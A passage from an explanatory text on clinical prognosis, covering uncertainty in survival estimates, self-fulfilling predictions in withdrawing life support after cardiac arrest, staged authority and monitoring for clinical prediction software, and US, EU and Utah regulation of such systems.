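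A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, considers it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that predictions are uncertain. A consultant had told the family that the patient had a 70 percent chance of survival, and the speaker now wonders "how reliable that figure could possibly have been". Knowing the uncertainty interval might have changed the treatment, and would have let the family weigh its effectiveness against its side effects. The speaker accepts that some people will not want the details, especially if only one treatment is available.

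This is one person looking back, and people who join such groups may want more information than most. In Takvorian and colleagues' survey, 88 percent of respondents wanted "all the details", but the question did not mention intervals. The evidence is too limited to support a general rule for or against mentioning intervals. It supports asking the patient how much she wants to know, and mentioning the interval when it could affect her choice or when she asks how sure the doctor is.

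If the woman asks, the doctor could say, "The 37 is our best estimate. For people like you at this hospital, the real number could be as low as 24 or as high as 52." If she wants any chance to live, she doesn't need more detail, because the ICU is the better choice at either figure as long as it adds enough to her chance on the ward. If she would accept a ventilator only with at least an even chance of survival, the interval matters more, because its upper end just reaches that limit. The doctor should then tell her that the best estimate is still well below it.

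A survival estimate doesn't describe what the next weeks would be like. Margaret Schwarze, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin, and her colleagues developed a method called Best Case/Worst Case, in which the doctor describes the best, worst and most likely course of each treatment. For the ICU, the best case might be that the patient spends five days on a ventilator and several weeks in rehabilitation, then returns home with some help. In the worst case, she would spend two weeks on the ventilator, unable to talk with her daughter, and die in the ICU. On the ward, the worst case might be a quicker death with her daughter beside her.

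The best and worst cases describe what could happen to her, whereas the interval from 24 to 52 describes uncertainty about how often people like her survive. A daughter who hears only the two stories may think they are equally likely, so the doctor should also give the frequencies. About 15 in 100 people like her would survive with their independence intact, 22 would survive with some loss of it, and 63 would die. The doctor can then ask the woman what she makes of this.

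## Withdrawing life support and self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose the woman goes to the ICU, and on her second night her heart stops. Staff restart it within ten minutes, but three days later she is still in a coma and on a ventilator. If her doctors stop the ventilator because they expect her never to wake, she will die, and her death will seem to confirm their prediction.

A self-fulfilling prediction appears correct because it helps to cause the outcome it predicts. A wrong decision about where a patient should go can also make a prediction come true, but staff usually have some chance to notice the mistake. A ward patient who gets worse can still move to the ICU, and a patient who went home too early can come back. After doctors withdraw life support, nobody can reverse the decision or find out whether it was a mistake, so withdrawal needs stronger evidence than any of their earlier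 decisions about the patient.

Experience does not correct these mistakes either, as Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* Suppose two doctors each withdraw life support from 100 patients. With more treatment, one of the first doctor's patients would have recovered, and 20 of the second doctor's would have. Both doctors see 100 deaths. Doctors can see the opposite mistake, because a patient they wrongly expected to recover stays in a coma or dies despite treatment. Doctors, and models trained on their patients, therefore get feedback when they are too optimistic but none when they are too pessimistic.

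### How a harmful model can look better

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that the usual measures of accuracy can improve when a model does harm. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20 percent chance of survival and another 100 patients an 80 percent chance. Both estimates are correct if everyone gets full treatment. A hospital then withdraws life support from every patient with an estimate below 50 percent. The last column shows what would happen if the hospital instead found a better treatment for those patients.

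| | Full treatment for all | Hospital withdraws life support from the 20% group | Hospital finds a better treatment for the 20% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the 20% group | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Survivors in the 80% group | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Withdrawal costs 20 lives, yet both measures improve. The better treatment saves 30 lives, and both get worse. (With full treatment, there are 100 × 100 pairs of a survivor and a non-survivor. The survivor has the higher estimate in 6,400 pairs and the same estimate in 3,200, which gives 8,000 out of 10,000. After withdrawal, there are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs, with 8,000 in the right order and 1,600 ties, which gives 8,800 out of 9,600.)

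The proof assumes a simplified hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. The hospital adopts a model that splits patients into two groups by one yes-or-no fact, and then treats only patients whose estimate is above a threshold. The policy changes for only one group, so only that group's outcomes can change. If the treatment helps both groups, no longer treating the group with the worse outlook widens the gap between their outcomes, which raises the model's AUC whether or not the model was accurate to begin with.

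In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital wants to spare some patients with advanced cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It gives the treatment only to the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped. These patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model's AUC remains good.

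AUC can also rise because some patients are doing better. If a hospital used to treat no one and now treats the patients with the better outlook, their outcomes improve, and the gap between them and the other patients may widen. A hospital can't interpret a change in AUC unless it knows whom it treated before. Real hospitals are more complicated than the one in the proof, since doctors have never treated all patients alike and most models use many inputs. The result still shows that a high AUC after deployment is not evidence that a model is safe.

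### Calibrated before and after

Calibration does reveal the harm in the example, because the model still predicts 20 percent survival for a group in which everyone now dies. But good calibration doesn't show that using a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital acts on it, using it has changed no group's outcomes. If 20 percent of a group survived before and 20 percent survive afterwards, either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to survival.

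They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes too far for decisions to withdraw treatment. If a model correctly gives some patients no chance of survival, stopping their treatment leaves survival at zero, so the model stays calibrated. Doctors hope for an unchanged outcome when they stop a treatment that cannot work, and stopping it spares the patients days on a ventilator.

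Retraining can remove the warning that calibration gives. Suppose the hospital in the example notices that nobody in the 20 percent group survives, and retrains the model on its recent patients. The new model gives that group a 0 percent chance of survival. It is perfectly calibrated, has an AUC of 0.92, and will stay that way for as long as the hospital keeps withdrawing life support from those patients. Nothing in the data now shows that 20 people in the group could have lived.

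To find them, researchers need similar patients whose treatment continued. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen subset of caregivers. For withdrawal, the closest thing to such a comparison comes from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest.

### The signs doctors look for

When the heart stops, the brain goes without oxygen, and many patients whose hearts start again never wake. The newest European guideline, *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025), by Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, recommends that doctors wait at least 72 hours before they judge the outlook of an unconscious patient. Under the guideline, a poor outcome is likely if the patient then has at least two of the six signs below and nothing else,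 such as sedation, explains them. The last column draws partly on a 2026 review, *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*.

| Sign | When to test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils do not react to light, and eyes do not blink at touch | 72 hours or later | Sedatives |
| No response in the brain's cortex to electrical pulses at the wrists | 24 hours or later | Poor recording, low body temperature |
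| Brain waves nearly flat, or bursts between flat stretches | After 24 hours | Sedatives |
| High blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein from damaged nerve cells | 48 or 72 hours | Burst red blood cells, which also contain it |
| Continuous jerking for 30 minutes or more | Within 72 hours | Shivering or tremor |
| Widespread damage on a brain scan | Days 2 to 7 for MRI | Doctors read scans differently |

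Any given sign is absent in many patients who will never recover. According to the review, only about 20 percent of patients with a poor outcome have lost both reflexes, and 30 to 65 percent have no response to the pulses. Doctors accept missing these patients because wrongly predicting a poor outcome could be fatal. In three studies with 1,791 patients in total, nobody who recovered well had met the guideline's earlier version of the two-sign rule, although the confidence intervals allow for a false positive rate of up to 3.7 percent.

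### What happens where withdrawal is rare

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, studied 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn life support from all of them more than 72 hours after a cardiac arrest, at least partly because they expected severe brain damage. The researchers matched these patients with others from one Korean and one Italian study in which withdrawal was rare or absent. Matched patients had the same number of signs of a poor prognosis and a similar chance of withdrawal, estimated from facts such as age and how long the heart had stopped. A good recovery meant independence in basic daily activities after six months.

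| Matched patients | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery, controls | Severe disability after withdrawal | Severe disability, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korean controls | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 20 of 133 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italian controls | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 17 of 69 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korean controls | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 4 of 297 (1%) | 41 of 298 (14%) |
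| Any number of signs, Italian controls | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) | 2 of 165 (1%) | 37 of 166 (22%) |

Including unmatched controls, 413 Korean and Italian patients had two or more signs, and none recovered well even though treatment continued. If these patients are typical, the true chance of a good recovery is probably below about 0.7 percent. It might be somewhat higher with full treatment, because doctors who expect a bad outcome may treat less intensively even where they never withdraw life support.

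The other patients, whose outlook was uncertain (at most one sign), are the worrying ones. The paper's abstract reports that 18 to 26 percent of controls in this group recovered well, but its results table gives those percentages for all matched controls, regardless of signs. About 150 of the 298 Korean controls and 72 of the 166 Italian ones had two or more signs, and none of them recovered well. All the good recoveries were therefore among the remaining 148 Korean and 94 Italian controls, at rates of about 37 and 46 percent. If the table is right, the abstract understates how often patients with an uncertain outlook recover well.

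These rates don't prove that withdrawal prevented so many recoveries, because the patients whose treatment stopped came from trials and the controls from observational studies, and doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for pessimism. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 17 or 18 percent of the withdrawal group, or about 85 people, might have recovered well if treatment had continued. The two trials had 2,768 eligible patients, so 85 fewer good recoveries would lower their overall rate by about 3 percentage points. Yet when the researchers matched all eligible patients, including those whose treatment never stopped, the rate was 31 or 32 percent in both the trials and the observational studies. Better care in the trials could have hidden a 3-point gap, or withdrawal may have prevented fewer than 85 recoveries.

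### What experts thought of patients who died

Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened if life support had continued. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American hospital. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors might already have limited treatment. At least three experts from an international group of 38 reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued life support.

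| Chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All experts put it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of deaths | 16% of deaths |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The first figure has drawn the most attention, but a case counts towards it if only one of three or four experts was optimistic, and a patient with a 1 percent chance of recovery would still fail to recover 99 times in 100. The disagreement among experts is more troubling. In 48 percent of cases, their estimates fell on both sides of 1 percent, so whether a family heard that there was "no chance" could have depended on which doctor was on duty.

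The experts knew that these patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. They had also trained in hospitals where, once life support is withdrawn, doctors can't find out whether they were wrong to expect a patient to die. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, and the experts rated all of them as having a good chance of recovery. This shows that the experts can recognize patients who are clearly doing well, but not that they can tell a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent one.

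The experts' estimates imply far fewer lost recoveries than the 17 or 18 percent from the matched comparison. Differences between the patients explain part of the gap. At the American hospital, 21 percent of those who died had an initial heart rhythm that a shock can correct, a sign of a better outlook, compared with 62 percent of the withdrawal group in the matched study. The rest of the gap could come from experts who are too pessimistic or from controls who were healthier than their records indicated. Neither study can settle this, but both suggest that some patients lose a real chance of recovery.

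### Waiting, repeating and admitting doubt

Doctors often don't wait 72 hours. At the American hospital, a quarter of the withdrawals for expected brain damage took place within 37 hours and half within 76. The same problem exists after severe head injuries. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours after these injuries too. In *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy*, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues examined 155,639 American patients with such injuries. Doctors withdrew life support from 21 percent of them, and half of those withdrawals took place within about 46 hours.

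Waiting allows sedatives to wear off and slow recoveries to become apparent. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* found that 12.9 percent of patients woke late, and that for the first 48 hours they looked the same as those who never woke. It recommends observing patients with a shockable rhythm for at least five to seven days. In *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, 74.3 percent of patients who woke after 72 hours had good brain function at six months.

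However, waiting doesn't help if doctors then act on weak evidence. Lagebrant and colleagues found that 54 percent of patients whose treatment stopped after the median time of 143 hours had two signs, compared with 71 percent of those whose treatment stopped earlier. Matched controls for the later group also tended to recover well more often (23 to 30 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for the earlier group). The later decisions may have been more doubtful, perhaps because doctors and families were tired of waiting for a clear answer.

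Repeating the tests is more informative than waiting alone. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 German patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Within seven days, 15 of them had at least two bad signs. One of those 15 later recovered well, and had no bad signs left by the second week. None of the 16 patients who had two or more bad signs at 14 days recovered well, though with so few patients the true rate of good recovery could still be well above zero. Using the first reflex test instead of the last raised the false positive rate from 3 to 18 percent.

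Even good tests leave many patients with an indeterminate outlook. In studies of the earlier European rule, almost half the patients were in this group, and 21 percent of those recovered. The 2025 guideline now also lists signs of a good outcome, such as moving purposefully in response to pain and continuous brain waves of normal strength. Nolan and colleagues cite a study of 104 patients with one bad sign and at least one good one, of whom 32 percent recovered well. The guideline formally recognizes indeterminate outcomes and calls for prolonged observation in such cases, according to the review *The neurological phoenix*.

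A prognostic model needs the same third category, "indeterminate." If its only output is a percentage, someone will eventually choose a cutoff and treat every patient below it as hopeless. For an indeterminate patient, full treatment should continue and staff should repeat the tests on a set date, much like the temporary plan for a patient whose case a system has deferred.

### Training a model when doctors have withdrawn treatment

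A model trained on hospital deaths reflects both when doctors withdraw life support and when patients cannot recover. In the head injury study, the hospital's withdrawal rate was among the three most important predictors of withdrawal, along with age and depth of coma. Two similar patients may therefore have different chances of dying because they went to different hospitals, and a model that predicts death would partly reproduce those hospitals' withdrawal practices.

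Developers can avoid some of this by treating withdrawal as censoring, the term statisticians use when they can follow a patient only up to a certain point. They would record that a patient whose treatment stopped on day four was alive until then, but would not count her as a death from brain damage, because nobody knows what would have happened with more treatment.

Suppose 100 comatose patients have lost their reflexes. Sixty of them also have a second bad sign. Doctors withdraw life support from 50 of these, and none of the other 10 recovers. Doctors also withdraw life support from 20 of the 40 patients without the second sign, and 6 of the other 20 recover. What share of all 100 would have recovered with continued treatment?

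| How the developer handles withdrawal | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure to recover | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Leaves those patients out | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Censors them and reweights the others | 12 of 100 (12%) |

The first method assumes that doctors were always right. The second assumes that the patients who continued treatment were typical, although doctors had mostly kept treating those with the better outlook. The third uses weights. Among the patients who continued treatment, each of the 10 with a second sign counts six times and each of the 20 without one counts twice, so the weighted group has the same mix of signs as the original 100. Standard methods for censored data omit this weighting and would lead to the same error as the second method.

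This reweighting depends on the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of the ICU with the ward. If doctors always withdraw life support after a certain test result, for example, no calculation can show what would have happened had they continued. Small samples can also mislead. Even if a fifth of the patients with a second sign could recover, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing no recoveries among 10. Developers can instead report the widest possible range, but it may be too wide to be useful. In Elmer and colleagues' data, the share of patients with a good outcome could be anything from 26 percent, if nobody who died could have recovered, to 86 percent, if all of them could have.

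Developers also have to remove inputs that reveal the decision to withdraw life support. A model trained on doctors' notes might learn that patients die soon after a "family meeting about comfort care". It would have an excellent AUC even though its predictions weren't based on brain damage.

A model meant to inform decisions about withdrawing life support needs to be tested on patients who stayed on it. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 of the patients it predicts will not recover would in fact recover, researchers need about 300 such patients who stayed on life support, none of whom recovered. Few hospitals could supply that many, so the data would have to come largely from places where withdrawal is rare. Deliberately continuing treatment elsewhere to check the model is hard to justify because, as Mertens and colleagues point out, it could lead to the outcome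 that the patient and family wanted to avoid.

### The case against endless delay

If the only aim were never to lose a recoverable patient, doctors would never withdraw life support. Judging from the Korean and Italian patients, of every 100 patients with two or more signs who stayed on treatment, about 15 to 25 would survive with severe disability, some of them unaware of their surroundings, and almost certainly fewer than one would recover well.

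Whether this is better than death depends on the patient's values. On the earlier scale, where death is 0 and a good recovery is 1, suppose 20 in 100 survive severely disabled and 0.7 recover well, the most that the data reasonably allow. Continuing then makes the woman worse off if she rates severe disability below about −0.035, which is only slightly worse than death. The threshold is much lower for a patient whose outlook is still uncertain. Among the 101 German patients, 33 recovered well, 25 survived with serious disability and 43 died within a year. A patient with those chances would have to rate serious disability below about −1.3 for stopping at once to be the better choice, leaving aside the burden of the treatment itself.

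Delay can also have consequences that are hard to undo. A patient with severe brain damage may start to breathe on her own, so that stopping the ventilator would no longer let her die. Her family may later have to make the harder decision to end tube feeding, or watch her live for years in a state she had said she would refuse. That risk is usually worth taking to wait a week for a clearer answer, but not to hold out for certainty, which may never come.

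The guideline therefore tells doctors to discuss the prognosis separately from the decision to withdraw life support. That decision should also take account of the patient's age, other illnesses, the condition of other organs and the patient's wishes. The Resuscitation Council UK gives British hospitals the same advice. Elmer and colleagues also accept that a family can rightly stop treatment when recovery is still possible, if the patient would not have wanted to go through what recovery required.

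Suppose the woman has one bad sign on the third day. She is older than most of the patients in these studies and her lungs were already failing, so her chance of a good recovery is probably lower than theirs, but one sign doesn't rule it out. Unless she has refused this kind of treatment, her doctors should continue it, repeat the tests over the next several days, and tell her daughter now which results would lead them to talk about stopping. If she has said that she would never accept a long time on a ventilator, they can stop sooner, and should record her refusal as the reason. Otherwise, someone who later trains a model on her case could mistake her choice for evidence that she could not have recovered.

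## Letting a system act alone, and watching it afterwards

Withdrawing life support is the last decision a hospital should leave to software. Other steps carry much less risk. If the woman is on the ward and her breathing gets faster, a system could order a blood test without asking anyone, and at worst she would get a needle prick she didn't need. A hospital can therefore increase a system's authority in stages, and stop where a mistake would do too much harm.

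### Authority in stages

Each stage should produce the evidence that justifies the next one.

| Stage | Evidence needed before going further | How it can mislead | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation on past records | Estimates match survival, overall and in each important group | Records may include results that arrived after the decision | Recalibrate or reject the model |
| Silent running on live patients | Estimates still match, and data arrive on time | One season may not resemble the next | Live data differ from the data in validation |
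| Alerts | Better care or fewer deaths than in a comparison group | Staff training may deserve the credit | Staff stop answering, or false alarms pass a limit |
| Action with a veto | Independent reviewers find few harmful actions | Few vetoes may mean that nobody checks | Staff fail to cancel planted errors |
| Unaided action on named steps | Continued comparison with patients treated without it | Rare harms take years to appear | Deaths pass a limit, or a fault causes serious harm |

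Local validation needs many more patients once a hospital looks at subgroups. Among patients with estimates near 37 percent, the hospital needs 360 to measure the survival rate to within 5 points. If one in ten of them is over 85, it needs 3,600 to measure the older group's rate as precisely. Checking 20 groups would produce about one false warning by chance, so the hospital should choose a few groups in advance, such as the very old and the frail, and set a margin of error for each. If a group has too few patients to judge, the system can stay at an earlier stage for that group alone.

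Testing a model on past records can make it look more accurate than it would be in use. A laboratory may take blood at eight o'clock and report the result at ten, but the result is often recorded under eight. In the test, the model's eight o'clock prediction can then use a result that nobody had until ten.

Testers can check how the model handles missing data by deleting results from the records of patients whose outcomes they know. The estimates should still match survival among those patients, and the uncertainty intervals should widen. To check how it handles unfamiliar patients, testers can train a version of the model without anyone over 85, then see whether it flags patients over 85 as unlike its training data. If it gives confident estimates for them instead, the hospital has to rely on the fixed age limit for deferral described earlier.

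In silent running, the system makes estimates for current patients, but nobody sees them. This reveals practical failures, such as the model missing a test because the laboratory renamed it. It is also the last chance to measure accuracy before the estimates affect treatment. If a hospital enrolls patients for six months to check estimates of six-month survival, it has to wait a year for the full results. Some staff will object to hiding a high-risk estimate from a patient's doctor, but an untested estimate might mislead the doctor.

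Action with a veto means that an order goes through unless a clinician cancels it within, say, ten minutes. A low cancellation rate could mean that the orders are sound or that staff aren't checking them. The hospital can test whether staff are checking by running exercises with invented patients and obviously wrong orders. If staff cancel only six of ten such orders, the veto is much weaker protection than it seems.

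The list of steps a system may take alone might include repeating a measurement, ordering a blood test, starting hourly checks and calling the rapid response team. Staff can undo all of these quickly, and a mistake soon becomes obvious. Implanted defibrillators already deliver shocks without human approval, but they respond to a heart rhythm they measure directly, and their effect is visible within seconds. Choosing the woman's bed is different because the effect may take six months to appear, and the choice depends on an uncertain 12-point benefit and on what she wants.

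The list of actions the system can take alone should leave out anything that reduces a patient's care, such as sending her home, refusing her an ICU bed or changing her resuscitation status. Steps that add care take up nurses' time, so the hospital should cap how many the system can order in a shift.

### When the system fails

If the alert software crashes, staff see no alerts, which is also what they see when every patient is well. Each screen should therefore show when the system last calculated a score, and a separate program should warn the nurse in charge if no new scores arrive for an hour. Staff then return to a method that works without the software, such as adding up NEWS by hand. Orders for extra checks should stand until a clinician reviews them, but any pending suggestion to reduce care should lapse.

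Staff can lose the skill of working without the system. Switching it off for one planned shift a month would keep them in practice and show whether they notice deteriorating patients on their own.

### Why accuracy becomes hard to measure

Suppose a model alerts staff when a patient's risk of death is above 18 percent, and it correctly gives each of 1,000 ward patients a 20 percent risk. The hospital starts to act on the alerts, which prevents a quarter of the deaths, so 150 patients die instead of 200. The model now seems to overestimate risk. If the hospital retrains it on these patients, its estimate for similar patients falls to 15 percent. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop and deaths go back to 200 per 1,000 patients.

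The opposite error is harder to spot. Suppose the hospital's patients become sicker, so that 27 percent would die without alerts. The alerts still prevent a quarter of those deaths, so about 20 percent die, as the model predicted. The model looks well calibrated, but it now underestimates the risk without alerts by 7 points. Successful treatment hides the model's decline, just as self-fulfilling predictions hide harm. In both cases, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without the system.

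### Four ways to keep a comparison

| Method | What it compares | Ethical objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Wards or patients with and without the tool | Some patients miss a possible benefit | Nobody yet knows that it is a benefit |
| Randomizing near the threshold | Similar patients just above and below it | Chance decides a patient's care | Both choices are about equally good for them |
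| Staggered introduction | Hospitals that start early and late | Some hospitals must wait | Few organizations can train everyone at once |
| Lasting group without the tool | A small random share of patients | They keep missing a benefit after others get it | The group can shrink or end once the benefit is clear |

A randomized trial gives the clearest evidence of a system's effect. Randomizing whole wards is usually better than randomizing patients, because a nurse who learns from alerts about one patient will probably watch the others differently. But trials take time, and their results may not hold after the software or the patients change.

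Randomizing patients near the threshold does them very little harm on average. Suppose an ICU stay has a burden of 5 points, and the hospital randomizes only patients with an estimated benefit between 3 and 7. If the estimates are right and spread evenly over that range, a randomized patient does half a point worse on average than under the rule. The woman's estimated benefit is 12 points, so the hospital would not randomize her, and it would learn little from the results about patients like her.

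Staggered introduction is the easiest to arrange, and drawing lots for the order makes it fairer and more reliable. But once the last hospital starts, no hospitals without the system remain for comparison, just when long-term monitoring should begin.

Only keeping a lasting group of patients without the tool solves that problem, but doing so raises the most serious ethical objection. Suppose alerts prevent 3 deaths per 100 high-risk patients, roughly in line with the adjusted RWJBarnabas figures. In a hospital group with 10,000 such patients a year, leaving out 5 percent would lead to about 15 more deaths a year. Routine monitoring of a proven tool does not justify those deaths. Leaving patients out is easier to defend when the benefit is still in doubt, or when the system's only job is to save staff time. Once the benefit is clear, hospitals could instead run a short randomized comparison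 of the old and new versions each time they update the model.

### Override logs and stopping rules

An override log records each recommendation, the data it was based on, what the clinician did instead and the reason, including any wishes of the patient. Outcomes alone cannot show whether the clinician or the software was right, so reviewers should judge a random sample of both followed and overridden recommendations, without knowing which choice came from the software.

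Changes in the log can reveal problems sooner than deaths do. If overrides fall from 20 to 3 percent while the model stays the same, staff have probably stopped checking its output. If doctors override the model twice as often for frail patients as for others, it may not account for frailty properly.

Stopping rules set in advance how much evidence of harm will make the hospital suspend the system. The table shows how many patients each of two equal-sized groups needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the death rate, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction. It assumes that 20 percent of high-risk patients die without the system.

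| Deaths with the system | Patients needed in each group | Additional deaths in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1,100 | 55 |
| 22% | about 6,500 | 130 |
| 21% | about 25,600 | 256 |

A hospital with 2,000 high-risk patients a year would need six and a half years, or 13,000 patients, to detect a rise from 20 to 22 percent. Eleven such hospitals together could do it in about seven months. If only 5 percent of patients were in the group without the system, the number of patients needed would rise to about 66,000.

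Checking the figures repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital checks ten times and suspends the system whenever the difference is significant at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 percent. Requiring significance at about the 1 percent level on each check brings it back to 5 percent.

Since death rates react so slowly, a hospital also needs rules that do not depend on them. Staff should review every death that occurs within a day of the system deciding not to call for help. A single serious injury from a clear software fault is reason enough to suspend the system without waiting for statistical significance.

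### What American law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision support for clinicians, and the current interpretation of that exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued a revised version on January 6 and a corrected one on January 29. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the corrected text, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

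- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information of a kind that clinicians already use.
- It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition matters most for urgent care. The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a proper review. For other uses, the FDA recommends a plain description of how the developers built and tested the model, and a notice when the patient's data are missing or corrupted.

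The guidance does not define "time-sensitive", but it gives examples. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help with planning. It does regulate software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation. The FDA also counts sepsis alarms as devices, along with software that monitors hourly oxygen readings for deterioration and a tool that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major center.

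The woman's 37 percent estimate of six-month survival could therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on its use. It resembles the transplant example if it helps her doctor plan a conversation, and the stroke example if it determines which bed she gets tonight. The distinction makes sense because a doctor's review protects patients only if the doctor has time to do it.

The guidance is not binding, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) does not consider it a fundamental move toward deregulation. Software that counts as a device can still act alone if its maker meets the FDA's requirements for that use. Models that hospitals build for their own use fit this scheme poorly. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress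 to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use.

New rules for more autonomous systems are at an early stage. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's plan to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A system that decided the woman's placement without a doctor would rate high on both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question how far the agency's authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's work. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on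 generative AI over the coming year.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment, as most software that guides treatment does. It also treats a list of stand-alone uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. Lawmakers recently delayed the rules for both, a change that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to July 27, 2026. The obligations now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A triage tool can also be a medical device, so a hospital that buys one should plan for the earlier date.

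The device rules may change again under a European Commission proposal, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), to make medical device law the main framework for these products. That law already applies, while the AI Act's high-risk obligations have yet to begin, and it puts software in the strictest class if decisions based on the software's output could cause death.

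The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system, but not that a clinician approve each action. Data protection law is the bigger obstacle to letting a system decide alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, and choosing between intensive care and a ward almost certainly does. When the decision uses health data, the exceptions require either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

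The woman could consent while she can still speak, although a frightened patient who needs a bed may not feel free to refuse. An unconscious patient could not consent, and Article 22 has no exception for emergencies. Having a doctor automatically approve every output would not be enough either. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

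### Utah's prescription experiment

The closest thing to legal permission for AI to make clinical decisions alone is in Utah, and it concerns repeat prescriptions. State and federal law normally do not let AI handle these. However, Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has indicated that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

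The first agreement, with the company Doctronic, dates from October 2025 and follows stages much like those above. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctors review each renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, and then 5 to 10 percent of renewals a month. The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

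The patient numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. If they found none in 1,250 patients, it could still be about 0.24 percent. Suppose the system later handles 2,000 renewals a month, 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, and doctors review 5 percent. Two dangerous renewals would occur each month, but doctors would find only one about every ten months. One benchmark is how often doctors agree with the system, but the agreement sets no minimum rate.

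Early results suggest the first stage is worth having. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Without review, about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that the doctor did not support. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

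About three months into the pilot, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, and there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. A doctor still had to authorize every request, so the system had not yet made any decisions alone, although the law already permitted it to.

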